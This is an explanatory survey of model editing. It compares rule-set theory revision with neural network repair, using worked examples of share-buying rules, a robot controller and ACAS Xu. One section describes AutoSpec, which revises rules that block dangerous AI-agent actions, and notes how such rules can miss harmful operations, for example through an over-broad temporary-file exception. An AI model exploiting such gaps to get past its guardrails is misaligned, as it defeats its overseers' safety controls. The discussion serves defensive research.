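# Editing a trained model to meet a new requirement: rule edits and neural network updates compared

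## The problem: a trained model and a new requirement

Editing a trained model means changing it to meet a requirement that training did not impose, while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. People need to do this when they find a fault in a model they are already using, or decide they want something more from it. Researchers who work with logical rules call the task theory revision. Those who work with neural networks mostly call it repair, though for language models, where the requirement is often one new fact, they usually call it knowledge editing.

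*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case. The researchers trained a small neural network to steer a mobile robot from a starting area to a goal by imitating an existing controller. They then added an obstacle. The network had made no mistake by the standard of its training, but it now had to keep the robot out of one region and still reach the goal. Such a requirement can contradict the training data, since the safe action near the obstacle may differ from the one the old controller would have taken.

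### The formal statement

Call the trained model M and the required property P. The task is to find a model M′ that satisfies P and differs as little as possible from M:

    minimise D(M, M′)   subject to   M′ satisfies P

Most of the difficulty lies in two choices: which inputs P covers, and what D measures.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a property as a pair of sets, an input set X and an output set Y. A model satisfies the property if its output falls in Y for every input in X. We can check this by running the model on every input when X is a finite list, but not when X is a region, which contains infinitely many inputs.

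Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that reads handwritten digits correctly in 96.5% of clean images but only 20% of images with artificial fog. Requiring correct answers on a hundred particular foggy images would be a property over listed inputs. A property over a region, although a thin one, could require the correct answer at every point on the straight line between a clean image and its foggy version, that is, at every density of fog.

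Safety requirements usually apply to regions of inputs. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. According to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022), engineers compressed the system's lookup table from 2 GB to about 2 MB by training neural networks to imitate it, but the networks gave unsafe advice for some inputs where the table had not. A safety property for these networks has the form "for every input satisfying A, the output satisfies B". *Prophecy* (2025), which presents a tool for inferring such properties, reports that proving them takes a lot of computation.

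Finding a repair is harder still. Cohen and Stricman put the two problems side by side in logical notation:

    checking:    for all x,  A(x) implies B(output of M on x)
    repairing:   there exist weights w such that, for all x,
                 A(x) implies B(output of the network with weights w on x)

Even the first is NP-complete for common networks, so every known method can take time exponential in the size of the network. The second is one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes, because a solver must search over weights and, for each choice of weights, over inputs.

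### A model made of rules

A rule-based model consists of clauses built from predicates, a predicate being a named condition that is true or false of an input. Koppel, Feldman and Segre, in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories*, use a toy theory of when to buy shares in a soft-drink company. Its first two clauses are:

    buy-stock ← increased-demand ∧ ¬product-liability
    product-liability ← popular-product ∧ unsafe-packaging

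The arrow stands for "if", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not". The clause's head, to the left of the arrow, is its conclusion. Its body, to the right, is a set of literals, each of which is a predicate or its negation. So the company faces lawsuits if its product is popular (and thus a target for sabotage) and its packaging is unsafe. The shares are worth buying if demand will rise and no lawsuits threaten. A conclusion that no clause supports counts as false.

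The full theory has two more clauses, which determine when demand increases. We omit them here and treat increased demand as directly observed. An input then assigns true or false to three predicates, so there are eight possible inputs, and the theory recommends buying on three of them. If the new requirement is never to buy when the product is popular, deleting `unsafe-packaging` from the second clause meets it. A reader can work out on paper that this edit changes exactly one of the eight recommendations, the one for a popular, safely packaged product with rising demand.

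For Koppel and colleagues, the aim of theory revision has the same two parts as the formula above. The revised theory should agree with all the examples and be as faithful as possible to the original.

### A model made of weights

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant, its bias. The units in the inner ("hidden") layers then apply a non-linear function, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

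Majd and colleagues give a network small enough to follow by hand. The numbers printed in their paper do not quite produce the behaviour that they describe. They do once one transposes the second weight matrix and reads one of the two test points as (100, 2) instead of (100, 20). With those corrections, the network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes:

    h₁ = ReLU(0.2·x₁ + x₂ + 0.2)
    h₂ = ReLU(0.01·x₁ + x₂ − 0.11)
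    y₀ = 0.5·h₁ + 2·h₂ − 0.2
    y₁ = h₁ − h₂ − 1

It sorts inputs into two classes, and the larger of y₀ and y₁ decides the class.

ReLU is made of two linear pieces, so a network built from it is also piecewise linear. Its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions (polytopes), and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions differ in which hidden units are "on", meaning that they receive a positive sum. For example, when x₂ is 0 and x₁ grows from zero, h₂ stays off until x₁ reaches 11, where the slopes of the outputs change.

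Training sets such weights automatically. It starts from arbitrary values and measures the error on a set of examples with a loss function L, such as the squared distance between outputs and targets. Gradient descent then computes how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. After many repetitions, the outputs fit the examples. Nothing in the procedure ties a weight to one nameable condition such as "unsafe packaging". For example, the weight 0.01 above affects the answer for every input where h₂ is on and x₁ is not zero.

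### Three measures of a small change

The simplest reading of "as little as possible" is that the edit itself should be as small as possible. For rules, the size of an edit is the number of literals and clauses added or removed. For networks, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, compare two networks of the same layout weight by weight. They measure the distance by either adding up the absolute differences (the L₁ norm) or taking the largest one (L∞). In their toy example with eight weights, the same modification has size 4 under L₁ and size 1 under L∞.

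One can compute the size of an edit without running the model, but size is a poor guide to how much the edit changes the model's behaviour, for rules as well as for neural networks. In the share-buying theory, removing the single literal `increased-demand` from the first clause changes three of the eight recommendations, while deleting the whole second clause changes only one.

Alternatively, one can count the inputs whose output changes. With eight inputs this is easy. With a network it means estimating from a test set, and You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, do so with the negative flip rate:

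    NFR = (number of test inputs that M gets right and M′ gets wrong) / (number of test inputs)

They care about such flips because a doctor who has learned where a diagnostic system errs will be caught out by new errors in a successor, even if the successor is better on average. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. When You and colleagues applied a repair method called Apricot to an image classifier, accuracy fell from 65.54% to 65.11%, but 1.33% of the test images went from right to wrong. New correct answers on other images offset most of these errors. The flip rate treats the old labels as correct, so where a new requirement contradicts those labels, an edit that meets the requirement will count as damage.

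The remaining option is to name a preserved set, a collection of inputs whose outputs the edit should keep. This can be a strict condition, but Majd and colleagues use a softer form. Their solver minimises the original training loss over samples from the original training domain while enforcing the new property, so drift on old inputs is penalised but not forbidden. Either form protects only the inputs included in the set.

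Majd and colleagues designed their two-input network to show that an edit can be small by the first measure but bad by the others. The point (9, 0) belongs in class 0, but the network puts it in class 1 because its outputs are y₀ = 0.8 and y₁ = 1.0. Raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the outputs to 0.94 and 0.93, which corrects the classification by a margin of 0.01. The same edit causes an error at the point (100, 2), which the network had correctly put in class 1. The outputs there change from 16.68 and 18.31 to 18.68 and 17.31, so the network now puts the point in class 0.

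Before the edit, the unit h₂ was just short of switching on at (9, 0). Doubling the weight lowers the point where it switches on from x₁ = 11 to x₁ = 5.5, so h₂ now has a small positive value at (9, 0), which is enough to change the decision. At (100, 2), h₂ was already on, so the effect of the edit is proportional to x₁. The edit adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to h₂, which moves the gap between the outputs by 3, more than enough to reverse a lead of 1.63.

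A different edit to the same network, raising the bias of y₀ from −0.2 to 0.01, also corrects (9, 0), with outputs of 1.01 and 1.0.

| | Weight from 0.01 to 0.02 | Bias from −0.2 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Inputs with x₂ = 2 that change class | x₁ from about 77 to about 134 | x₁ from about 77 to about 80 |
| Class of (100, 2) | changes, now wrong | stays correct |

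The bias edit is 21 times worse than the weight edit by size, but about 19 times better by the number of inputs affected along that line. Whether a preserved set rules out the weight edit depends on which inputs it contains. A set that includes (100, 2) rules it out, but the weight edit would change nothing on a set made up of inputs with x₁ = 0, because the edited weight multiplies zero.

### Why not train again?

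Sotoudeh and Thakur explain why it is often not an option to add the failing inputs, with the right answers, to the training data and train a new model from scratch. Their example is SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters (weights and biases). Its accuracy is 93.6% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but 18% on a set of natural, unusually difficult photographs. It labels one picture of a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. Training SqueezeNet takes days or weeks, even though it is much smaller than a modern language model.

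The original data may also be unavailable because it contains private medical records or trade secrets, has been lost, or had to be deleted by law. Retraining gives no control over D. It can change the network's behaviour anywhere and introduce new faults, and Goldberger and colleagues warn that the retrained network may be very different from the original. Majd and colleagues add that feeding failing inputs back into training can produce oscillation, where improving accuracy in one region reduces it in another.

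Fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent from the existing weights on a small new set of examples, avoids the expense of full retraining and doesn't need the old data. It makes the remaining problem worse, however, because the network may forget what it learned from the larger set. When fine-tuning fails, the engineer can't tell whether another learning rate would have worked, because gradient descent cannot show that no good repair exists.

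From these difficulties Sotoudeh and Thakur derive four demands on a repair, where N is the faulty network, N′ the repaired one and X the set of inputs known to fail:

- *Efficacy*: N′ is correct on every input in X.
- *Generalization*: N′ is correct on inputs similar to those in X.
- *Locality*: N′ behaves as N did on inputs dissimilar to those in X.
- *Efficiency*: the repair procedure itself runs fast enough to be useful.

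Generalization and locality are in tension, and judging either depends on which inputs count as "similar", which the definitions leave open. Locality is easy to achieve on its own. In the tests by You and colleagues, a method called GenMuNN caused almost no negative flips on any of five data sets, but it repaired nothing on four of them. The weight edit above achieves efficacy but not locality, since (100, 2) is far from (9, 0). Sotoudeh and Thakur's own algorithm pursues locality by using a linear-programming solver to find the smallest possible change to the parameters of one layer. This provides a guarantee about the first measure, but experiments are needed to determine how it affects the other two.

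### The verifier and the loop

When a requirement is a property over a region, we need to establish that the edited model satisfies it everywhere in that region. A verifier is a procedure that either proves the property or returns a counterexample, an input in the region on which the model fails. A falsifier is faster, but it only searches for counterexamples and cannot prove that none exist.

A verifier also makes it possible to reduce a region to a list. Goldberger and colleagues describe the cycle, now usually called counterexample-guided repair:

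1. Run the verifier on the current model. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise add the counterexample to the repair set, the list of inputs that the edit must correct.
3. Find the smallest edit that makes the model correct on the whole repair set, and return to step 1.

Each round solves the problem only for the listed inputs. But if the loop stops, the verifier has proved the property for the entire region, and Boetius and colleagues show that the final model is also optimal by whatever measure step 3 minimised. Step 1 takes most of the computation. Each round creates a new network, and a complete verifier would ordinarily restart its proof from scratch. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the old network's proof to verify the new one faster.

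The loop can run forever, as Boetius and colleagues show with a one-parameter model. The model outputs θ − x, the property requires a non-negative output for every x between 0 and 1, and the edit should keep θ as close to zero as possible, so the answer is θ = 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, it reports x = 1, the edit sets θ to 1, and the loop ends. A verifier that returns any violation it finds might instead report 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, with each edit setting θ to the latest value. These values approach 1/2 but never reach it, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

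Given a verifier that always finds the worst violation, they prove that the loop terminates for linear models and for single ReLU units, under mild conditions on the property. They also prove that it can fail to terminate for networks when the region is unbounded. They leave open the case that engineers mostly face, a full network and a bounded region. The theoretical danger did not appear in their experiments, where verifiers that stopped at the first violation still led to repairs. On the larger networks, these verifiers usually led to repairs sooner, because finding the worst violation takes so long.

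If the rule set uses finitely many true-or-false predicates, the loop must end as long as step 3 can always find an edit. There are only finitely many possible inputs, and each round adds a new one to the list.

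## Editing a rule set clause by clause

Koppel and colleagues list four operators for revising a theory made of clauses: add a literal to a clause, delete a literal from a clause, add a clause, and delete a clause. Adding a literal puts one more condition on a clause, and deleting a clause removes one way of reaching its conclusion. If no clause relies on the negation of another clause's conclusion, these two edits can only narrow the conclusion, meaning that some inputs may lose it but none can gain it. Under the same condition, deleting a literal or adding a clause can only widen it.

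This already limits the side effects. If an engineer wants a theory to recommend fewer purchases and uses only the two narrowing operators, they know without running anything that the edits won't add new purchase recommendations.

Negation can reverse the direction of an edit's effect. The top clause of the share-buying theory requires that there be no product liability, so any edit that widens `product-liability` narrows `buy-stock`. When the edit in the previous section deleted `unsafe-packaging` from the liability clause, lawsuits therefore followed in more cases and purchases in fewer. The direction reverses if there is an odd number of negations between the final conclusion and the edited part, and stays the same otherwise. If two routes lead to the same part, one with an even number of negations and one with an odd number, the edit may add the conclusion for some inputs and remove it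 for others.

### The inputs that an edit can reach

The direction of an edit determines how outputs can change but not where. In *Tractability of Theory Patching*, Argamon-Engelson and Koppel use what they call the disabling set to identify where outputs can change.

Suppose an edit adds a literal to a clause. On every input where the new literal is true, the clause works as it did before. On every input where the literal is false, the clause cannot apply, and the theory behaves exactly as if someone had deleted it. These latter inputs form the disabling set:

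    x outside the disabling set:  M′(x) = M(x)
    x inside the disabling set:   M′(x) = output of M with the clause deleted

Adding a clause also has a disabling set. In one of their examples, a theory of cups, an object must be liftable to count as a cup. The edit adds a second way to be liftable, fitting in the hand, which it defines as being small and having no straw. Every small object without a straw is now liftable whatever the older clauses imply, so the liftability requirement can no longer stop it from being a cup. Those objects are the disabling set, and the edit changes nothing for all others.

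Two edits to the same component have identical effects if they have the same disabling set, even if they are written differently. Deleting a component is the extreme case, in which the disabling set contains every input.

The set is an upper bound on the change in behaviour. An input in it may keep its output because the theory never derived the conclusion for it or because another clause also supports the conclusion. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel let an edit introduce new predicates only if these are defined using directly observable ones. If a new definition used another clause's conclusion, they would no longer count the edit as a revision of a single component.

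### A worked edit

The full share-buying theory has four clauses:

    C1: buy-stock ← increased-demand ∧ ¬product-liability
    C2: product-liability ← popular-product ∧ unsafe-packaging
    C3: increased-demand ← popular-product ∧ established-market
    C4: increased-demand ← new-market ∧ superior-flavor

Five predicates are directly observable, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible inputs. The new requirement is that the theory never recommends buying when the packaging is unsafe. The original theory violates this requirement. If an unpopular product with unsafe packaging has a new market and a superior flavour, C4 predicts more demand, C2 predicts no lawsuits, and C1 recommends buying.

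The edit adds one literal to the top clause:

    C1: buy-stock ← increased-demand ∧ ¬product-liability ∧ ¬unsafe-packaging

A short proof shows that the edited theory satisfies the property. C1 is the only clause with `buy-stock` as its head, and an unsupported conclusion counts as false, so the theory can recommend buying only when the whole body of C1 is true. That body now contains `¬unsafe-packaging`, so no input with unsafe packaging can lead to a purchase. The proof doesn't depend on C2, C3 or C4, so it will still hold after any later edit to them. It would also work just as well with five hundred observable predicates.

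Counting the side effects takes a little more work. The table divides the 32 inputs into four groups of eight.

| Popular product | Unsafe packaging | Inputs | "Buy" before | "Buy" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| yes | yes | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 32 | 9 | 7 |

In the first row, demand rises on the four inputs with an established market and on one without, which has a new market and a superior flavour. In the second row, demand rises on no inputs because C2 predicts lawsuits. In the last two rows, the product is unpopular, so C3 cannot apply and demand rises only with a new market and a superior flavour. Two inputs in each of these rows meet that condition, one with an established market and one without.

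The edit's disabling set is the 16 inputs with unsafe packaging. The theory already did not recommend buying on 14 of them, so only two recommendations change. Both violated the new property, so any theory that satisfies it would have to change them too. No edit that satisfies the property can therefore change the output on fewer inputs, which is the second measure in the previous section.

The edit makes the literal `¬product-liability` redundant. Lawsuits require unsafe packaging, which C1 now rules out directly, so the literal no longer affects any recommendation. It is harmless, but redundant literals will accumulate if people edit a theory this way for years.

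### Finding the clause to change

A person can find where to edit a four-clause theory by reading it. For larger theories, Koppel and colleagues built an algorithm, Probabilistic Theory Revision (PTR), to find the place automatically. PTR starts from labelled examples, some of which the theory misclassifies, and traces how each proof succeeds or fails.

PTR gives every clause and literal a weight, the probability that it needs no revision. An expert can supply these weights, or PTR can use defaults. PTR then processes one example at a time in two passes. The upward pass starts from the observable predicates and computes the probability that the unknown correct theory derives the conclusion for this example. The downward pass compares that probability with the correct label and adjusts the weights by a version of Bayes' rule. This lowers the weights of clauses and literals that contributed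 to a wrong answer and raises the weights of those that contributed to a right one.

Take an input where only `unsafe-packaging` and `new-market` are true, and suppose that the right answer is to buy. The theory declines because it cannot derive `increased-demand`. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the expert be certain of C1 and its two literals (weight 1) and give everything else a weight of 0.9. There are two ways in which the correct theory might derive the demand:

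- `superior-flavor` does not belong in C4, and C4 is otherwise sound. The probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- Neither `popular-product` nor `established-market` belongs in C3, and C3 is otherwise sound. The probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009.

One mistake is more likely than two, so PTR assigns most of the blame to `superior-flavor`, lowering its weight from 0.9 to about 0.09. The weights of the two literals in C3 drop only to about 0.83. PTR revises an element when its weight falls below a threshold, which Koppel and colleagues set at 0.1 in their worked example, so a single example would be enough to trigger a revision here.

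Next, PTR compares the flow of proof for each example with and without the suspect element, which shows whether the example needs the element or is harmed by it. If some examples are harmed and none needs it, PTR deletes the element. If some are harmed and others need it, PTR runs a standard decision-tree learner to find a condition that separates the two groups and attaches that condition to the element.

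Koppel and colleagues run PTR on six labelled examples, four of which the original theory gets wrong. C3 is the first to fall below the threshold. One example needs it, a popular product with an established market and a celebrity endorsement. Two others suffer from it, and neither has the endorsement. PTR therefore adds `celebrity-endorsement` to C3. Later it deletes `superior-flavor` from C4, and the theory then classifies all six examples correctly:

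    C3: increased-demand ← popular-product ∧ established-market ∧ celebrity-endorsement
    C4: increased-demand ← new-market

The old and new theories together use six observable predicates, so all 64 possible inputs can be enumerated. The two theories disagree on 12 of them: the new theory stops recommending a purchase on two and starts recommending one on ten. Four of the 12 correspond to the examples that PTR had to correct. Nobody had labelled the other eight, and the examples do not contain the facts about soft drinks needed to tell whether those changes are welcome generalization or side effects.

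Koppel and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, PTR ends with a theory that classifies every supplied example correctly. The computation needed to process one example grows only in proportion to the size of the theory. But the proof covers only these examples. One of the six examples requires a purchase when the packaging is unsafe, so the revised theory violates the property from the worked edit. To enforce a property that forbids an outcome, one needs a method that accepts the property itself as input.

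### Searching for the smallest revision

Answer set programming is one way to state such a requirement directly. An answer set program is a collection of clauses, and a solver looks for assignments of true and false that fit them. These assignments are its answer sets. A clause with an empty head is an integrity constraint, which rejects any answer set that makes its body true. The property from the worked edit takes one line:

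    ← buy-stock ∧ unsafe-packaging

Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, turn revision into a search of this kind. Their method rewrites each clause so that the solver can switch its literals off or add exceptions. Applied to C1, and with the notation slightly simplified, the rewriting gives:

    buy-stock ← try(1,1) ∧ try(1,2) ∧ ¬exception(1)
    try(1,1) ← increased-demand
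    try(1,1) ← del(1,1)
    try(1,2) ← ¬product-liability
    try(1,2) ← del(1,2)

If the solver includes the fact `del(1,1)`, then `try(1,1)` is true on every input, which has the same effect as deleting the first literal of the first clause. If it includes the clause `exception(1) ← unsafe-packaging`, the result translates back into C1 with `¬unsafe-packaging` added, the same edit as before. So every solution contains a complete list of its changes to the theory. The solver can also minimise the length of that list, and Corapi and colleagues define the best revision as the one with the fewest operations.

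The method was tested on rules for sharing files. Each participant was supposed to share a block of a file before downloading another, except for VIPs, who could download freely. The rules as written had two faults. They made no exception for VIPs, and one rule used the wrong variable name, so it required the downloader and the supplier of the block to be the same person. The designer described a sequence of six downloads and shares and listed which of five downloads should count as violations.

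The solver's first revision satisfied that list but was still wrong. It added the VIP exception correctly, but it dealt with the faulty variable by deleting the condition that contained it, so the edited rules produced violations at every point in the sequence. The designer had ruled out particular violations at particular times but had not said there should be no others. Once the designer added this to the requirement, the solver took 23 seconds to correct the variable and write a missing rule about misuse.

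The guarantee therefore covers the cases the designer supplies. Corapi and colleagues prove that the search misses no solution within the space of allowed rules, and that with a complete set of cases the revision would converge on the intended rules. A complete set has 32 inputs for the share-buying theory, but more than a billion for a theory with 30 observable predicates.

*Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) applies the approach to rule sets that define a game's legal moves and their consequences. Finding a minimal repair is too hard for an ordinary answer set program with optimisation, so the paper uses one program to guess a repair and another to check it. The repair can change the heads of rules as well as their bodies, and it records each change as an entry that identifies the rule and the new content. Extra constraints keep the results readable, for instance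 by preventing a repaired rule from containing both a condition and its negation.

King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, minimises the number of changed consequences instead of the number of operations. He studied rules that have to comply with higher rules, as a contract has to comply with the law. In his example, a phone app collects sound recordings and its rules forbid users to turn off their microphones, but a government rule forbids such a ban in private places. Deleting the ban would achieve compliance in a single operation, but it would also let users turn off their microphones everywhere else. For a given sequence of events, King's measure compares the facts that hold at each step under the original and revised rules, so lifting the ban only in private places counts as a smaller change.

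King's prototype uses recorded choices in the same way, with integrity constraints that rule out every violation of the higher rules. For example, it found that the app could stop demanding children's location if one clause had the added condition that the user is not a child. To keep the search manageable, King resolved one violation at a time and then tested the suggested revisions together. As in the file-sharing case, the revised rules comply for the sequence of events that the user provides.

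### AutoSpec: editing the safety rules of AI agents

The most recent system of this kind, *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), edits rules that restrict what AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model that can run code, change files or control a robot. Developers often place hand-written rules between the agent and its tools to block dangerous actions. *AutoSpec* revises these rules when users report that the rules blocked a harmless action or allowed a harmful one.

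The starting rules come from AgentSpec, a framework in which experts write rules by hand. Each rule has a trigger, such as "before the agent runs Python code", and a body made of predicates. AutoSpec edits only the body. It can use a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain, such as `destructive_os_inst`, which is true when the code would delete files. A trace is the series of events recorded in one session of the agent. The rules classify the whole trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any event.

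AutoSpec has four edit operators, and they differ slightly from those of Koppel and colleagues:

| Operator | What it does | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | adds a predicate to a body | block less |
| AddException | adds a negated predicate to a body | block less |
| Relax | deletes a literal from a body | block more |
| AddDisjunct | adds a new rule | block more |

None of the operators deletes a rule. Ma and colleagues show how they combine, using the example of a rule that blocks every destructive file operation. The rule raises false alarms when an agent clears temporary files, so AutoSpec adds the exception `¬is_temp_file`. It also misses deletions made through the Python function `shutil.rmtree`, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for that function.

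AutoSpec finds such edits in a counterexample-guided loop, with labelled traces in place of a verifier. It passes the traces that the current rules get wrong to ILASP, a program for inductive logic programming, which means learning clauses from examples. ILASP looks for the simplest combination of predicates that holds in all the missed unsafe traces and in none of the false alarms. AutoSpec itself then builds candidate edits from those predicates, which limits the search. Some candidates combine a narrowing change with a widening one. AutoSpec scores every candidate on the full set of labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules.

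The score is mainly F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of blocked traces that really were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the rules block:

    F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ma and colleagues used 291 traces. Of the 191 code traces, the 91 unsafe ones came from an existing benchmark of risky code, and a language model generated the 100 safe ones. The other 100 traces came from a simulated household robot, and 52 were unsafe. The comparison included the unedited expert rules, a language model that classified traces after seeing five examples of each class, the same loop without ILASP, and a random search over edits.

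| Method | Code: F1 | Code: false alarms / misses | Robot: F1 | Robot: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules, unedited | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| Loop without ILASP | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| Random search | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

The expert rules blocked too much code and too few robot actions, and AutoSpec corrected both. The search took four rounds and about 20 seconds for code, and five rounds and about 12 seconds for the robot. In a separate test that started from a code rule that never fired, the loop reached an F1 of 0.98. It reached only 0.20 without ILASP, and 0.72 when it could make only one edit at a time.

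The headline scores of 0.98 and 0.93 are probably too favourable. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on traces held out from editing, but the reported numbers do not fit that description. Every row of the robot results implies a test set with 52 unsafe traces, as many as in the whole collection. In the code domain, the baselines' misses and recall imply 38 unsafe traces, whereas AutoSpec's precision of 0.960 with two false alarms implies 48. Both of AutoSpec's scores are also identical to its final scores on the traces used for editing.

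A second experiment gives a better idea of performance on new cases, because AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and was tested on the rest. Its F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robot. The robot score is lower than the language-model classifier's 0.881, but the two scores come from different test sets. The code score may overstate performance, because the prompts for the safe traces asked for harmless operations that would avoid triggering the security predicates, and AutoSpec builds its rules from those predicates.

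Ma and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking AutoSpec's edited rules against the labelled traces. This does not prove that the rules satisfy a property over all inputs, and the loop can accept an edit that still leaves some of the traces wrong. The check can also miss problems in the disabling set. After the exception for temporary files is added, the first rule is switched off for every destructive operation on which `is_temp_file` is true, including kinds that never appeared in the traces.

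Many properties could be proved by checking every case. With 24 predicates, an event has at most 2²⁴ combinations of truth values, about 17 million, and a computer can check a property of a single event on each of them. Such a proof would still depend on the predicates being accurate. If `is_temp_file` mistakes an important file for a temporary one, provably correct rules can still allow the file to be deleted. The proof also would not cover dangers that arise from a sequence of events, such as reading a password and later sending it to a stranger, unless a predicate keeps track of the earlier step.

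The edits are at least easy for people to inspect. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners how easy it would be to improve each system by modifying it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave AutoSpec's rules an average of 4.83 and the language-model classifier 2.73.

### Decision trees and additive models

A decision tree also lets a person see where an edit will take effect. It applies a series of tests to an input, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the output. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so changing a leaf's output changes the model's output for exactly the inputs that reach that leaf. Unlike someone editing a rule set, the editor does not have to check whether another clause supports the same conclusion.

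How precise such an edit can be depends on the tests in the tree. Suppose that a tree reproduces the original share-buying theory and tests packaging first. One of its leaves then holds the two inputs with unsafe packaging, an unpopular product, a new market and a superior flavour. These are the same two inputs that the worked edit changed, and relabelling the leaf is enough to satisfy the property. But an equally accurate tree could test popularity first and never test packaging for unpopular products, since packaging makes no difference to them in the original theory. The corresponding leaf would hold four inputs, two of them with safe packaging. Relabelling it would satisfy the property but ruin two good recommendations. To avoid this, the engineer would have to split the leaf with a new test on packaging.

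*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) automates this kind of repair for group fairness requirements, which compare a model's decisions across groups of people. Each path through the tree corresponds to a box-shaped region of inputs. The method divides these boxes more finely where necessary and uses a constraint solver to choose new outputs. The repaired tree must meet the fairness requirement, and the method limits the semantic difference, which is how far the tree's behaviour departs from the original's. If a fair repair exists, the method finds one whose semantic difference is at most α times the smallest possible, for any α above 1 that the user chooses.

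An additive model computes a separate contribution from each feature of an input and adds them up:

    score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that a person can plot and redraw. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for doing so. Its example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. A doctor who expects the risk to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87 can select that part of the age curve and replace it with a smooth slope. The tool immediately shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy and which kinds of patients it affects. It also keeps a history, so the doctor can undo the edit or record the reason for it. The follow-up paper, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), describes two such editing projects and a user study.

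Some properties of an additive model are easy to prove. Suppose risk must never fall as age rises from 81 to 87 if nothing else about the patient changes. If age appears in only one curve, all the other terms cancel when we compare two ages, so checking that this curve never slopes downward in that range proves the requirement holds for every possible patient.

The drawback is that the edit affects every patient in the age range, whatever their other features. Patients of the same age get the same change in score, but their predicted risks may change by different amounts. Models of yes-or-no outcomes usually add up log-odds, and raising the log-odds by 0.3 takes a risk of 5% to 6.6% but a risk of 50% to 57%. A doctor who wanted to correct the model only for 84-year-olds with asthma could not do it by redrawing the age curve. The model would first need a term that combines age and asthma.

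## When a rule edit is hard to find or reaches too far

The edits to the share-buying theory were easy partly because a reader can take in its four clauses at once. Rule sets used in practice are larger. Siemens Corporate Research's project page *Theory Revision* reports that maintaining an expert system's rules over their lifetime can cost as much as developing them.

### Finding any patch at all

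Argamon-Engelson and Koppel study a problem they call theory patching. An algorithm must make a theory classify every labelled example correctly by revising only the components marked as open to revision. The revision doesn't have to be small. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for propositional theories, whose predicates have no variables, whenever the algorithm may delete open components.

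Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a theory. Take the puzzle of finding truth values for a, b and c that satisfy (a or b) and (not a, or c) and (not b). The corresponding theory is:

    r ← d1 ∧ d2 ∧ d3
    d1 ← a
    d1 ← b
    d2 ← ¬a
    d2 ← c
    d3 ← ¬b
    a ← A
    b ← B
    c ← C

Only the literals A, B and C in the last three clauses are open to deletion. In the only example, all three are false and the theory should derive r. Deleting A makes a true, and otherwise a is false. Each choice of deletions therefore assigns truth values to a, b and c, and a successful patch is a solution to the puzzle. Here the solution is to delete A and C and keep B. With n open literals, there are 2ⁿ choices.

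The difficulty comes from edits that both help and hurt. For example, deleting A supports d1 but removes one of the two supports for d2. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel show that patching takes only polynomial time if a theory meets two conditions that rule out such conflicts.

One condition is that edits have monotonic effects, meaning that revising a given open component can only add final conclusions or can only remove them. This condition can fail only where one route to a component has an even number of negations and another has an odd number. The share-buying theory meets the condition because `product-liability` appears only under a negation and `increased-demand` appears only without one.

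Monotonic effects make it easy to detect errors that no permitted edit can fix. The algorithm deletes every open component whose removal can only add conclusions, which gives the most general theory that the permitted edits can produce. If that theory doesn't derive the conclusion for an example, no revision will. Deleting the other open components instead gives the most specific theory, and no revision can prevent the conclusions it still derives. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel call such classifications stable.

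In one theory of cups, an object is graspable if it has a handle, or if it is small, ceramic and dry. Suppose only the handle clause and the literal `ceramic` are open to revision. A light, open vessel with a flat bottom that is not small and has no handle meets neither condition for being graspable, even if `ceramic` is deleted. If the examples label it a cup, the error is stable, meaning that no permitted revision can fix it. The engineer must then open another component to revision. Checking whether an error is stable takes time proportional to the size of the theory. Failed fine-tuning of a neural network does not prove that a repair is impossible.

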